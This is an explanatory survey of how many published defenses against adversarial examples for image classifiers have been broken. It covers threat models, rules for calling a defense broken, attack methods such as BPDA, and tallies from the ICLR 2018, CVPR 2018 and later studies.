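# How many published defenses against adversarial examples have been broken: lists, leaderboards and counts

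## What a defense claims and what counts as breaking it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Well-chosen changes to the pixels can make a classifier mislabel a picture of a cat, even when a person would hardly notice the changes. A defense is a method meant to prevent this. Some defenses change how the classifier learns, some clean up the picture before classifying it, and others try to detect altered pictures and reject them.

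Researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that only a handful had held up, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still called robustness to small, bounded changes to the input largely unsolved in *Position*. "Hundreds" and "a handful" are the impressions of researchers who have broken many defenses. Calculating a failure rate requires defining failure, and papers define it in several ways.

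### The claim

A robustness claim is meaningful only relative to a threat model, the stated limits on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide these limits into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. A malware author, for example, only cares about getting a malicious program labelled harmless. A "white-box" attacker knows the model's full design and weights, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. They advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, as cryptographers do when they publish the algorithm and keep only the key secret.

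For images, the limit on capability is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Under the most common measure, the max-norm, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the usual budget is 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For a classifier f and a picture x with true label y, an altered picture x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and no pixel value in x′ differs from its value in x by more than ε.

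The budget also limits the accuracy a defense can truthfully claim. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) gives a clear example. With a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every digit into the same flat grey square. No classifier can tell identical images apart, so the best possible accuracy is 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. A reader who sees a higher figure at that budget can tell, without running any code, that the evaluation contains a mistake.

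Papers on defenses normally report two accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes it as the percentage of points for which the attack could not find an adversarial example. If a model labels 9,000 of 10,000 pictures correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 2,000 of those, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 70%.

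That second number depends on the attack as much as on the model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the popular use of the term to accuracy under one specific attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at or near the original picture and computes the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the model's error fastest. It takes a step in that direction, moves the result back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats, often a hundred times or more. A different attack, or the same attack with a better step size, can give a lower figure for the same model.

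### Why a failed attack proves so little

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of pictures for which no permitted alteration fools it. Researchers usually can't compute this figure, because even one small picture has far too many permitted alterations to try. Instead, they use attacks to search for alterations that fool the model. Finding one proves that the model can be fooled on that picture, but finding none could mean either that the picture is safe or that the search missed something. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and stronger attacks can only lower that limit.

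Random sampling can miss a rare failure that an adversary would deliberately search for. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

An attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this an asymmetry.

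Croce and Hein tested one model whose robust accuracy has both a proven lower limit and an upper limit set by attacks. Its designers trained it on MNIST in a way that made its robustness provable, and the proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its published figure under attack was 96.38%. Croce and Hein ran four different attacks separately, which left between 93.97% and 96.84% of the pictures correctly labelled. Counting a picture as lost if any of the four succeeded lowered the figure to 93.96%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Most defenses come with no proof, so their only lower limit is zero.

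Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A hole in the proof leaves the theorem unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. Their test, based on this idea, modifies the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the perturbation budget, then runs the attack from the defense's original evaluation. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure against the original defense is not evidence of robustness, though the defense might still be sound. This complicates counting, because some defenses have worthless evaluations but have never been beaten.

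The 2019 guide lists easier checks that can reveal a flawed evaluation. Every attack should succeed if there is no limit on how much it can change the input. Allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful, and an attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who cannot. If doubling the number of steps still finds new adversarial examples, the attack had stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues warn against using the list to certify a defense, since a useless defense could pass every check and some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 did not pass them all.

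### Four terms

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Off-the-shelf attacks use settings that worked on earlier models, so a new defense may foil them by accident. Researchers are supposed to attack their own defenses adaptively before publishing, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that many reuse an "adaptive" attack from an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own.

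Obfuscated gradients are a common reason why attacks fail to find adversarial examples that exist. PGD needs a usable gradient, and a defense can spoil the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong (from rounding operations, for example), gradients that vary because the defense is random, and gradients that vanish or explode in very long computations. Croce and Hein point out that multiplying all of a classifier's internal class scores by a large constant leaves every label unchanged but can make the computed gradient round to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. One workaround applies when a defense cleans the picture with a step that has no gradient and the cleaned picture looks much like the original. The attacker runs the real defense forwards but computes the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

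Adversarial training means training the model on adversarial examples. For each training picture, an attack looks for the permitted change δ that maximizes the model's error L, and training then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce that error. Formally, training seeks the θ that minimizes the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ) over training pictures x with labels y, where the maximum is over all δ within the budget. In 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues named adversarial training and its variants as the only empirical defenses that attackers had been unable to circumvent. However, adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the protection does not carry over from one threat model to another. Robust models also label ordinary pictures less accurately than undefended models do. The gap has narrowed, but *VanillaBench*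 (2026) still describes it as substantial.

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a given budget alters the model's prediction. If the proof is correct, no future attack within that budget can push robust accuracy below the certified level. But the budgets that designers can certify are typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. The proof also covers only the specific images that someone has checked, according to the 2019 guide.

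### Rules for calling a defense broken

The guide requires an attack to stay within the defense's stated threat model. If a defense claims robustness up to a certain total (Euclidean) change, an attack that succeeds under a max-norm budget provides useful information about the defense but does not break it, because the claim was about a different kind of change.

There is less agreement about how far accuracy must fall. In a hypothetical case, a defense has a clean accuracy of 90%, and its authors claim a robust accuracy of 70%. An outsider then designs a new attack that lowers robust accuracy to 50% within the same budget.

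| Rule | Threshold in the invented case | Verdict at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed figure is false | below 70% | broken |
| Accuracy falls substantially below the claim | no fixed number | broken, if 20 points is substantial |
| Robust accuracy is below half of clean accuracy | below 45% | not broken |
| Robust accuracy is near zero | a few percent | not broken |

So the claim is wrong by 20 points, and a count of broken defenses could still leave this one out.

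All of these rules have some basis in the literature. The 2019 guide follows the first rule. It says that if follow-up work cuts a claimed 99% accuracy to 80%, later papers should report 80%, because "the original result is wrong". Tramèr and colleagues consider a defense circumvented when they substantially reduce its accuracy from the claim, and say that reaching 0% was not their goal. The half-of-clean rule comes from *AutoAdvExBench*, for which Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed a single cut-off to score automated attacks. The "near zero" rule is closest to what people tend to imagine when they hear that a defense has been broken. Athalye and colleagues distinguish defenses they circumvented completely from those they circumvented partially.

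The half-of-clean rule ignores the accuracy claimed for a defense. Another invented defense might have 90% clean accuracy and a claimed 40% accuracy under attack, and the claim might be exactly right. The rule would still count it as broken, because 40% is below the 45% line. This hardly matters for a benchmark that measures the power of attacks, but it would be a serious error in a tally of false claims.

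Another option is to compare the defense with a baseline model. Tramèr and colleagues report that they could reduce the accuracy of most of the defenses they studied to that of a baseline. Suppose the first invented defense combines adversarial training with a new component. If adversarial training alone also keeps 50% accuracy, the new component has contributed nothing, and "broken" seems a fair word for it even though the combined model still resists half the attacks. If the baseline is an ordinary model that keeps 0%, the same 50% looks like a real improvement, though smaller than claimed.

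Whether a defense counts as broken can also depend on the perturbation budget, ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that an attack may do well at one value of ε and poorly at another, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that testing at a single budget can make a failed attack look like real robustness. This is one reason the 2019 guide recommends plotting accuracy against budget. Most counts use the result at only one budget and record only whether the defense was broken.

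The first rule fits the question "how many published claims were false?" and is closest to the ordinary meaning of a refutation. But it needs a margin, because almost any stronger attack lowers a reported figure by a point or so. Without one, nearly every defense would count as broken, including adversarial training. Below, a "break" is a demonstration that a defense falls well short of its claimed robust accuracy within its own threat model, and each count appears with its own threshold.

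### What a count has to contain

Even with a settled rule for what counts as broken, the number of broken defenses isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. We also need to know how many defenses have been published, how many of those outsiders have properly tested, and how many of the tested ones held. In another invented example, outsiders test 20 of 200 published defenses, and 16 break while 4 hold. The failure rate among tested defenses is 16/20, or 80%. Among all published defenses, the share known to have failed is 16/200, or 8%. The share that would fail if someone tested them all could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, because the 180 untested defenses could all hold or all break. A better attack could also break the 4 that held.

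Most counts give only the number of defenses broken. Carlini wrote in 2024 that he had broken over 30 published defenses, but he did not say how many he had tried to break. Incentives explain much of this. Failed attacks tend to go unreported because they prove nothing about the defense and make thin papers. Testing is also slow. According to the 2019 guide, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses they studied as evaluating their security. The guide also put the ratio at one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers proposing defenses.

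The third quantity is also incomplete. According to the *AutoAdvExBench* paper, academics typically do not regard breaking one defense as a research contribution, and published attack papers tend to cover many defenses at once. A successful attack on a single defense may therefore go unpublished.

The evidence comes in several forms. Some batch tests take every eligible defense from one conference, which fixes the denominator in advance. In others the attackers choose their targets, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they picked defenses that illustrated different ideas. Attacks on single defenses, like the one Carlini describes, examine one claim closely. Community lists such as the RobustML website collect defenses and the attacks on them. Surveys repeat totals from attack papers, as *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) does with the total from Tramèr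 and colleagues. Leaderboards run the same attacks on every entry. The best known, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RobustBench*, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

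## Tests of every eligible defense at one conference

A batch test can support a failure rate only if the defenses are chosen without regard to which ones the attackers can beat. Athalye and colleagues met this condition by testing every defense accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers and came without a proof. Nine defenses qualified. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks circumvented six of those completely and one partially. The other two kept the accuracy their designers had claimed.

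### Which papers qualified

The rule excluded two accepted papers that proposed certified defenses and one that claimed security only against black-box attackers. These three bring the total to 12 defense papers, but Athalye and colleagues gave it as 13 when they presented the work, without explaining the extra one. So 7 of the 12 or 13 defense papers at the conference were known to have failed, and three or four were untested.

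An early version of the paper reported 7 of 8 because it left out cascade adversarial training, one of the two defenses that held, so the figure is easy to misquote.

It is debatable whether one of the nine belongs in the group. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) studies a measure (LID) based on the distances between an example and its nearest neighbours. Adversarial examples tended to score higher on it than ordinary pictures, and the researchers offered a detector based on LID as a "proof-of-concept". They told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defense. But they had also tried an adaptive attack on their own detector and reported that the attack never succeeded, which amounts to a robustness claim. Leaving LID out would change the result only slightly, from 7 of 9 (78%) to 6 of 8 (75%).

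All nine papers had passed peer review at a selective conference, so the result is not direct evidence about defenses from rejected papers, preprints or less selective venues. Those defenses might do worse.

### The nine results

Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under the threat model its designers had defined. If a paper claimed robustness on both MNIST and a harder dataset, they attacked only the version for the harder one. They used the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they used 1,000 random pictures and tried to force a particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than causing any error.

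Most of the claimed accuracies in the table below come from their paper. The figures for stochastic activation pruning and plain adversarial training come from the community list RobustML. The 79% for thermometer encoding is from *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman and colleagues, 2018), and the 96% for Defense-GAN is from *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017). RobustML lists higher claimed accuracies than the table does for random resizing (86%) and PixelDefend (70%), so those two defenses may have lost more accuracy than the table shows.

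| Defense | Data and budget | Claimed robust accuracy | After the 2018 attack | Why the original tests missed the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% alone, 79% with adversarial training | 0% alone, 30% with adversarial training | The encoding has no usable gradient |
| Input transformations: for example, rebuild the picture from patches of clean pictures | ImageNet, Euclidean budget | over 60% | 0% | Some steps have no gradient and some are random |
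| LID detector | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | no accuracy figure | 5% | The nearest neighbours change as the picture changes, so the gradient misleads |
| Stochastic activation pruning: switches off random parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 51% at 4/255 | 0% at 8/255 | The gradient is random |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8/255 | 33% | 0% | The designers' attack fitted only a few fixed random patterns |
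| PixelDefend: moves the picture towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% | The gradient vanishes over a long computation |
| Defense-GAN: replaces the picture with a similar generated one | MNIST, Euclidean budget | 96% | 55% | The gradient breaks down over a long search |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 47% | Held |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, about 4/255 | 16% | no reduction | Held |

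Both defenses that held are forms of adversarial training, and neither relies on hiding the gradient. The cascade version also trains the model to give similar scores to a picture and its altered copy. Both papers included tests against strong iterative attacks, so the accuracies they claimed were already low. The cascade version is a weak defense, with 16% accuracy under attack compared with over 70% for plain adversarial training at the same perturbation limit. Its claim held because the original tests had measured its accuracy properly.

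The half-of-clean rule would also give 7 of 9, but a different seven. Defense-GAN would pass in 2018, because 55% is more than half of its classifier's clean accuracy of about 99%. Cascade adversarial training would fail, unless its clean accuracy was below 32%.

Four of the six completely broken defenses came from papers that also proposed combining them with adversarial training. The zeros in the table and PixelDefend's 9% are for the defenses alone. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that they had not usually tested the combinations. In those they did test, PixelDefend added nothing to adversarial training, and thermometer encoding lowered accuracy to 30%, from 47% for adversarial training alone.

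The designers of the broken defenses had tried seriously to test them. The attackers estimated that evaluation took up about half of most of the papers. They reproduced the papers' results using the original, weaker attacks, and showed their own results to the designers. Guo and colleagues, who had proposed the input transformations, replied privately that their defense might be stronger against an attacker who lacked full information about how it rebuilds the picture from patches, which is a narrower claim than the one being tested.

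### Attacking a defense that has no gradient

Several of the attacks used a method that Athalye and colleagues named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). To compute a gradient, software runs the network forwards from pixels to class scores, then works backwards, multiplying the derivatives of each step. If one step has a derivative of zero, or no derivative, the attacker gets no useful gradient for the pixels. BPDA keeps that step in the forward run and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward run.

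In the simplest case, g is a cleaning step and f an ordinary classifier, so the defended model computes f(g(x)). Because g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Clean the current picture x with the real defense to get g(x).
2. Feed g(x) to the classifier and compute the gradient of its error with respect to g(x).
3. Change x, the picture before cleaning, in the direction of that gradient.
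4. Move x back inside the perturbation budget if necessary, and repeat.

The gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it points in a useful direction often enough to produce an adversarial example.

Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute because its output doesn't resemble an image. With ten levels, entry k of the code is 1 if the pixel value exceeds k/10, and 0 otherwise. A pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and raising it to 0.68 leaves the code unchanged. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels, where it does not exist. The substitute replaces each jump with a ramp. Entry k becomes x − k/10 when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. At 0.66, the first six entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and all six rise with the pixel value, so the attacker can calculate which way to move the pixel.

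The forward run must still use the real encoding for the attack to work well. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

Buckman and colleagues' own attack for encoded images left a model without adversarial training at 50% accuracy. BPDA cut the same kind of model to 1% at about half the budget and to 0% at the full 8/255. On the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy against Buckman's attack, then cut it to 30% with BPDA. They think combining the encoding with adversarial training did worse than ordinary adversarial training because the model had learned to resist only the weaker attack.

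The original paper contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples made on a different model reduced the defense's accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept against attackers with full access.

To attack a defense that uses randomness, the attacker runs it many times on the same picture and follows the average gradient, a method known as expectation over transformation. Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing and padding, had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Sampling patterns at each step was enough to cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the picture in all ten trials.

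### Later corrections to two of the results

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) described a defense (SAP) that randomly switches off some of a network's internal units on each run. It tends to keep the most active units and scales up the ones it keeps. The attackers built their own implementation of SAP, which was incorrect.

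Dhillon, one of SAP's designers, and Carlini, one of the attackers, corrected the record in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). SAP averages its output over several runs, but the copy attacked in 2018 left this step out. To keep clean accuracy at about 83% without averaging, the copy had to draw twice as many samples of units as the designers prescribed, so fewer units switched off and the defense was weaker. The 2018 attack did not work against a correct version. It produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

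Adversarial examples made on the undefended network succeeded more often, 70% of the time, which suggested that SAP was obscuring the gradient. Dhillon and Carlini therefore applied BPDA, keeping the random switching in the forward run and ignoring it in the backward run. Accuracy fell to 0.1% at a budget of about 8/255. RobustML lists SAP's claim at 4/255, but the original SAP paper had tested budgets both above and below 8/255.

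The verdict on SAP was correct, but the published evidence for it was wrong for more than two years. Carlini took sole responsibility for the mistake. The episode also shows that a count of broken defenses can be too high, because a faulty copy of a defense is easier to break. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because both teams had released their code. When Athalye and colleagues first wrote up their study, only four of the defenses had complete public code.

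Defense-GAN, at first only partially broken, was later broken completely. This defense uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a digit. It searches for the generated picture closest to the input and classifies that picture instead. *Defense-GAN* (2018) reports that a single-step attack lowered accuracy only from 99.7% to 98.8%. Its designers argued that an attacker would have to trace the gradient back through the whole search, which took 200 steps in their tests.

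Athalye and colleagues avoided the search by looking for generated pictures that resembled the original digit and fooled the classifier. They found such pictures, and the average change needed was only about 1.4 times as large as on an undefended model. A perfect search would return these pictures unchanged, so they would still fool the classifier. But Defense-GAN's imperfect search usually returned a slightly different picture, and the attack failed. BPDA worked on 45% of pictures, leaving 55% accuracy, and the team presented Defense-GAN as an open challenge in its conference talk.

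Jalal and colleagues met that challenge in a 2019 revision of their paper. They too searched among generated pictures, but chose ones that still fooled the classifier on average after small random changes, so an imprecise search was less likely to undo the attack. The attack cut accuracy to 3% within the same budget, and to 5% with the settings that Defense-GAN's designers had recommended. Attacks had now reduced all seven of the ICLR defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients to single-digit accuracy.

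### The two white-box defenses at CVPR 2018

Two of the three ICLR attackers repeated the exercise for that year's Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) counted two white-box defenses at the conference and tested both. Their short note does not list the papers they excluded as not white-box.

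Pixel deflection randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones, then smooths the picture to remove the noise. RobustML lists its claimed accuracy as 81% on pictures that the undefended model labels correctly. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) cleans the picture with a trained network. Its listed claim is 75% accuracy under perturbations of up to 4/255, the same as its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

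Pixel deflection and HGD both fell to 0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. Attacking pixel deflection required BPDA because the pixel replacement has no gradient. The attack forced a chosen wrong label on 97% of pictures, counting a picture as a success only if the label appeared in at least nine of ten runs. HGD's cleaning network has an ordinary gradient, so Athalye and Carlini ran standard PGD through the whole system and forced the chosen label every time.

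Whether HGD counts as broken depends on what its designers claimed. Liao and colleagues wrote that the white-box attacks in their paper "should be called oblivious attacks", meaning that the attacker is unaware of the defense. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against such attacks is not useful. Carlini had introduced the oblivious attacker in earlier work only as an extremely weak opponent, which many existing defenses could already resist. They also pointed out that even a black-box attacker may know that a defense is in place.

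They are right about HGD's practical value. But under the rule that an attack must stay within the stated threat model, their result shows that HGD is ineffective against an informed attacker without refuting its designers' claim. Both CVPR defenses therefore fail against a white-box attacker, but only one of the two claims was clearly shown to be false.

### No later census

As of October 2026, no later test of every eligible defense from one conference or one year is known. In the best-known follow-up, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from three major conferences and broke all of them. They chose which defenses to attack, so the result is not a failure rate for those conferences.

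Carlini writes in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving* that later broken defenses often had the same flaw as the ICLR 2018 group, even when their papers argued at length that they did not. He is describing defenses already known to be broken, so this doesn't show what share of all defenses fail. The two whole-conference tests together cover eleven defenses from a single year, too few for a precise estimate, and Athalye and Carlini took part in both.

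## Attack papers that chose their targets

In most batch tests, the attackers choose a set of published defenses rather than covering a whole conference. In four such studies, published between 2017 and 2023, attackers tested 39 defenses and evaded or weakened every one. But some defenses lost all their accuracy under attack while others lost about five percentage points, and some attackers had much more freedom than others in choosing their targets.

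### The first ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to label adversarial examples correctly had failed, so some researchers tried to detect them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors and evaded them all. The detectors came from the "first seven papers released" on detection, which appeared within about a year. Choosing papers by date left little room to pick weak targets. Carlini and Wagner also write that they broke all existing detection methods. If so, the study covered nearly all detectors from the first year of that research, but no other kind of defense.

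They altered pictures so that the classifier gave them a chosen wrong label and the detector missed the change, then measured the average Euclidean distance from the originals. They did not fix a perturbation budget and report the remaining accuracy. A good detector would force that distance to be large enough for a person to see the changes.

On MNIST, pictures had to be changed by an average distance of 2.05 to fool an undefended network. Two detectors trained on adversarial examples raised that distance to 2.26 and 2.31. Kernel density estimation, which checks whether the network's internal response to a picture resembles its responses to training pictures with the same label, raised it to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. But on CIFAR-10 this detector failed even against an attacker who was unaware of it, because it rated 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical than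 the original pictures.

The most effective detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged any picture on which the answers varied. On CIFAR-10 it raised the distance an attack had to move an image about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". In their summary, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. All ten were evaded, so the study supports a count of ten broken defenses, or five if only those that added no robustness are counted.

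Some designers had tested their detectors only against attackers who did not know a detector was in use, so an attack that relied on full knowledge of the detector might fall outside what they had claimed. Carlini and Wagner therefore also tried an attacker who was unaware of the detector. Six of the ten detectors still did much worse than their designers had believed, because the new attack was stronger than the ones used in the original tests. One detector, which uses the network's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples made by two older attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

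Some of these results may overstate the detectors' weaknesses. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them, and they found the inner-layer detector very hard to train. A poor copy is easier to break, as the later erratum on stochastic activation pruning showed. The two detectors trained on adversarial examples also did badly on CIFAR-10, but neither design team had claimed that its detector worked on that dataset. Catching 70% of adversarial examples there meant wrongly flagging 40% of ordinary pictures. On MNIST, the two detectors caught about 98% when the attacker was unaware of the detector.

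Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector did well in their own tests because adversarial MNIST digits contained more of certain pixel patterns that ordinary digits rarely contain. This difference arose because the border of an MNIST image is almost always exactly black, and standard attacks changed it slightly. When Carlini and Wagner kept their changes out of those patterns, the detector missed the adversarial digits. On CIFAR-10, adversarial and ordinary images did not differ in this way.

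### Thirteen defenses from major conferences

For their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues required each defense to have passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and to be one that "clearly illustrates some concept". If two defenses shared an idea, or the researchers expected both to fail in the same situations, the study included only one. Carlini, who took part, later described the selection more loosely, as thirteen defenses that "looked interesting".

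The defenses in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" are not a random sample, because the researchers chose them partly by how they expected them to fail. But they were not simply looking for easy targets. They chose the defense ME-Net partly because its designers had tested it thoroughly, and they expected another, asymmetrical adversarial training, to withstand their attacks. They also say they reported on every defense they initially selected, which would mean they omitted none that withstood attack.

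All thirteen defenses fell short of their claims, although according to Carlini only three of the papers lacked an adaptive attack by the designers themselves. Many of these attacks pursued the wrong objective or stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

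The successful attacks used techniques that were already well known, so better testing before publication could have shown that most of these claims were wrong.

#### How one of the thirteen failed

The defense called k-winners-take-all changes how a neural network passes information from one layer to the next. Each layer produces a list of numbers y. The defense keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero:

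φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example with k = 2, a layer produces 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 and passes on 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third number to 0.51, the layer passes on 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0 instead. Many such switches in a deep network make its class scores jump when the picture barely changes. Between jumps the scores stay almost flat, so the gradient is a poor guide to how a larger step would change them.

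The designers intended this. They wrote that their function "purposely invalidates the neural network model's gradient". On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, they claimed 13.1% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

They had also tried adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if their training starts from different points. Examples made on one typically fool the other less than half the time, so this test could hardly have disproved a claim of 50%.

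The attackers worked towards a better test in three steps:

1. They ran standard PGD for 400 steps instead of the designers' 40. The model's error jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.
2. They plotted the class scores along a random direction. Changes of less than 0.1% were enough to move the scores from one flat stretch to another, which explained why PGD was getting lost.
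3. They stopped relying on the gradient at a single point. At each step they made 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture and estimated the average slope of the error around it. The copies landed on many different flat stretches, so the average showed the overall direction in which the error rose.

The final attack ran for 100 steps and used two million perturbed copies of each picture. It cut accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained model and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. A network of the same type (ResNet-18) keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding k-winners-take-all removed almost all of that protection. Tramèr and colleagues saw lower robustness in several combinations of a defense with adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding, the models had learned to resist only weak attacks.

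Other claims took less work to refute. One defense combined several networks trained to differ in their predictions for the less likely labels. Its designers claimed 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01, against attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three attempts per image cut it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack cut it to zero.

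#### How far the thirteen fell

Eight of the defenses dropped to 5% accuracy or less on CIFAR-10. They include a scheme based on error-correcting codes, which fell from a claimed 57% to under 5%, and two detectors that the attackers evaded completely.

Two more defenses gave almost no protection, measured by how much an attacker must change an input. One was meant to resist changes to a small number of pixels in MNIST digits. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker changes 55 pixels, but a typical successful attack changed only 14.8, about the same as on an undefended model. The other detects altered recordings in speech recognition. The median change needed for a successful attack was 46 on a scale of 65,536 with the detector and 41 without it.

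The remaining three kept some of their accuracy:

- Mixup Inference blends each picture with others before classifying it. Its designers reported roughly 57% accuracy under their adaptive attack, and the new attack left 43.9%. The same network without the blending kept 42.5%, so the defense had added almost nothing.
- ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. With adversarial training it fell from 50% to 32%, which is less than adversarial training achieves alone. Without adversarial training it fell from 35% to 15%, but the attackers could not get the underlying network below 10%. They thought this remarkable for a network that had never seen an adversarial example in training.
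- Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector. One version fell from 30% to 11% and another from 55% to 37%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures.

The last of these had a careful evaluation with one mistake. Once an attacker has made the classifier call a cat a dog, only the dog detector has to accept the picture. But the designers' attack raised the score of whichever wrong class's detector was highest, so it could waste the perturbation budget on the truck detector. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time and tried all nine. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts then lowered accuracy by only one more point, so they thought their figures were close to the true ones.

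All 13 defenses count as broken by the attackers' own threshold, which is a substantial fall below the claimed robustness. Ten would count under a stricter rule that required nearly all the protection to disappear.

The risk of error from faulty reimplementations was lower than in the 2017 study. All thirteen defense teams had published their code or shared it on request. Twelve confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

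### Nine defenses that do extra work on each picture

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defenses of a type that became popular after most of the thirteen. An ordinary classifier stays fixed after training, but a test-time defense runs a new round of optimization on every picture it receives, adjusting either the picture or the network before giving an answer.

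They call their selection "a representative variety of the latest adaptive defenses". They left out older defenses because earlier studies had already analysed them, and newer ones because those appeared during or after their own work. They also listed similar defenses they had not tested. Six of the nine defenses they tested came from major conferences, one from a workshop and two from preprints, so the set was not limited to work that a selective conference had accepted.

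All nine did worse than their designers had reported. Croce and colleagues highlight the four that lost more than half of their robust accuracy. Three fell from 51.0% to 3.7%, 65.1% to 12.6% and 69.7% to 33.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The fourth fell from 34.5% to 5.6% at a smaller budget of 2/255. Its designers had claimed 50% but left some settings undocumented, and 34.5% was the best Croce and colleagues could reproduce with the original kind of attack.

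The other five lost between about 5 and 13 percentage points. If any loss counts as a break, all nine defenses were broken. The count drops to five if a break requires a loss of at least 10 points, and to four if it requires at least 20.

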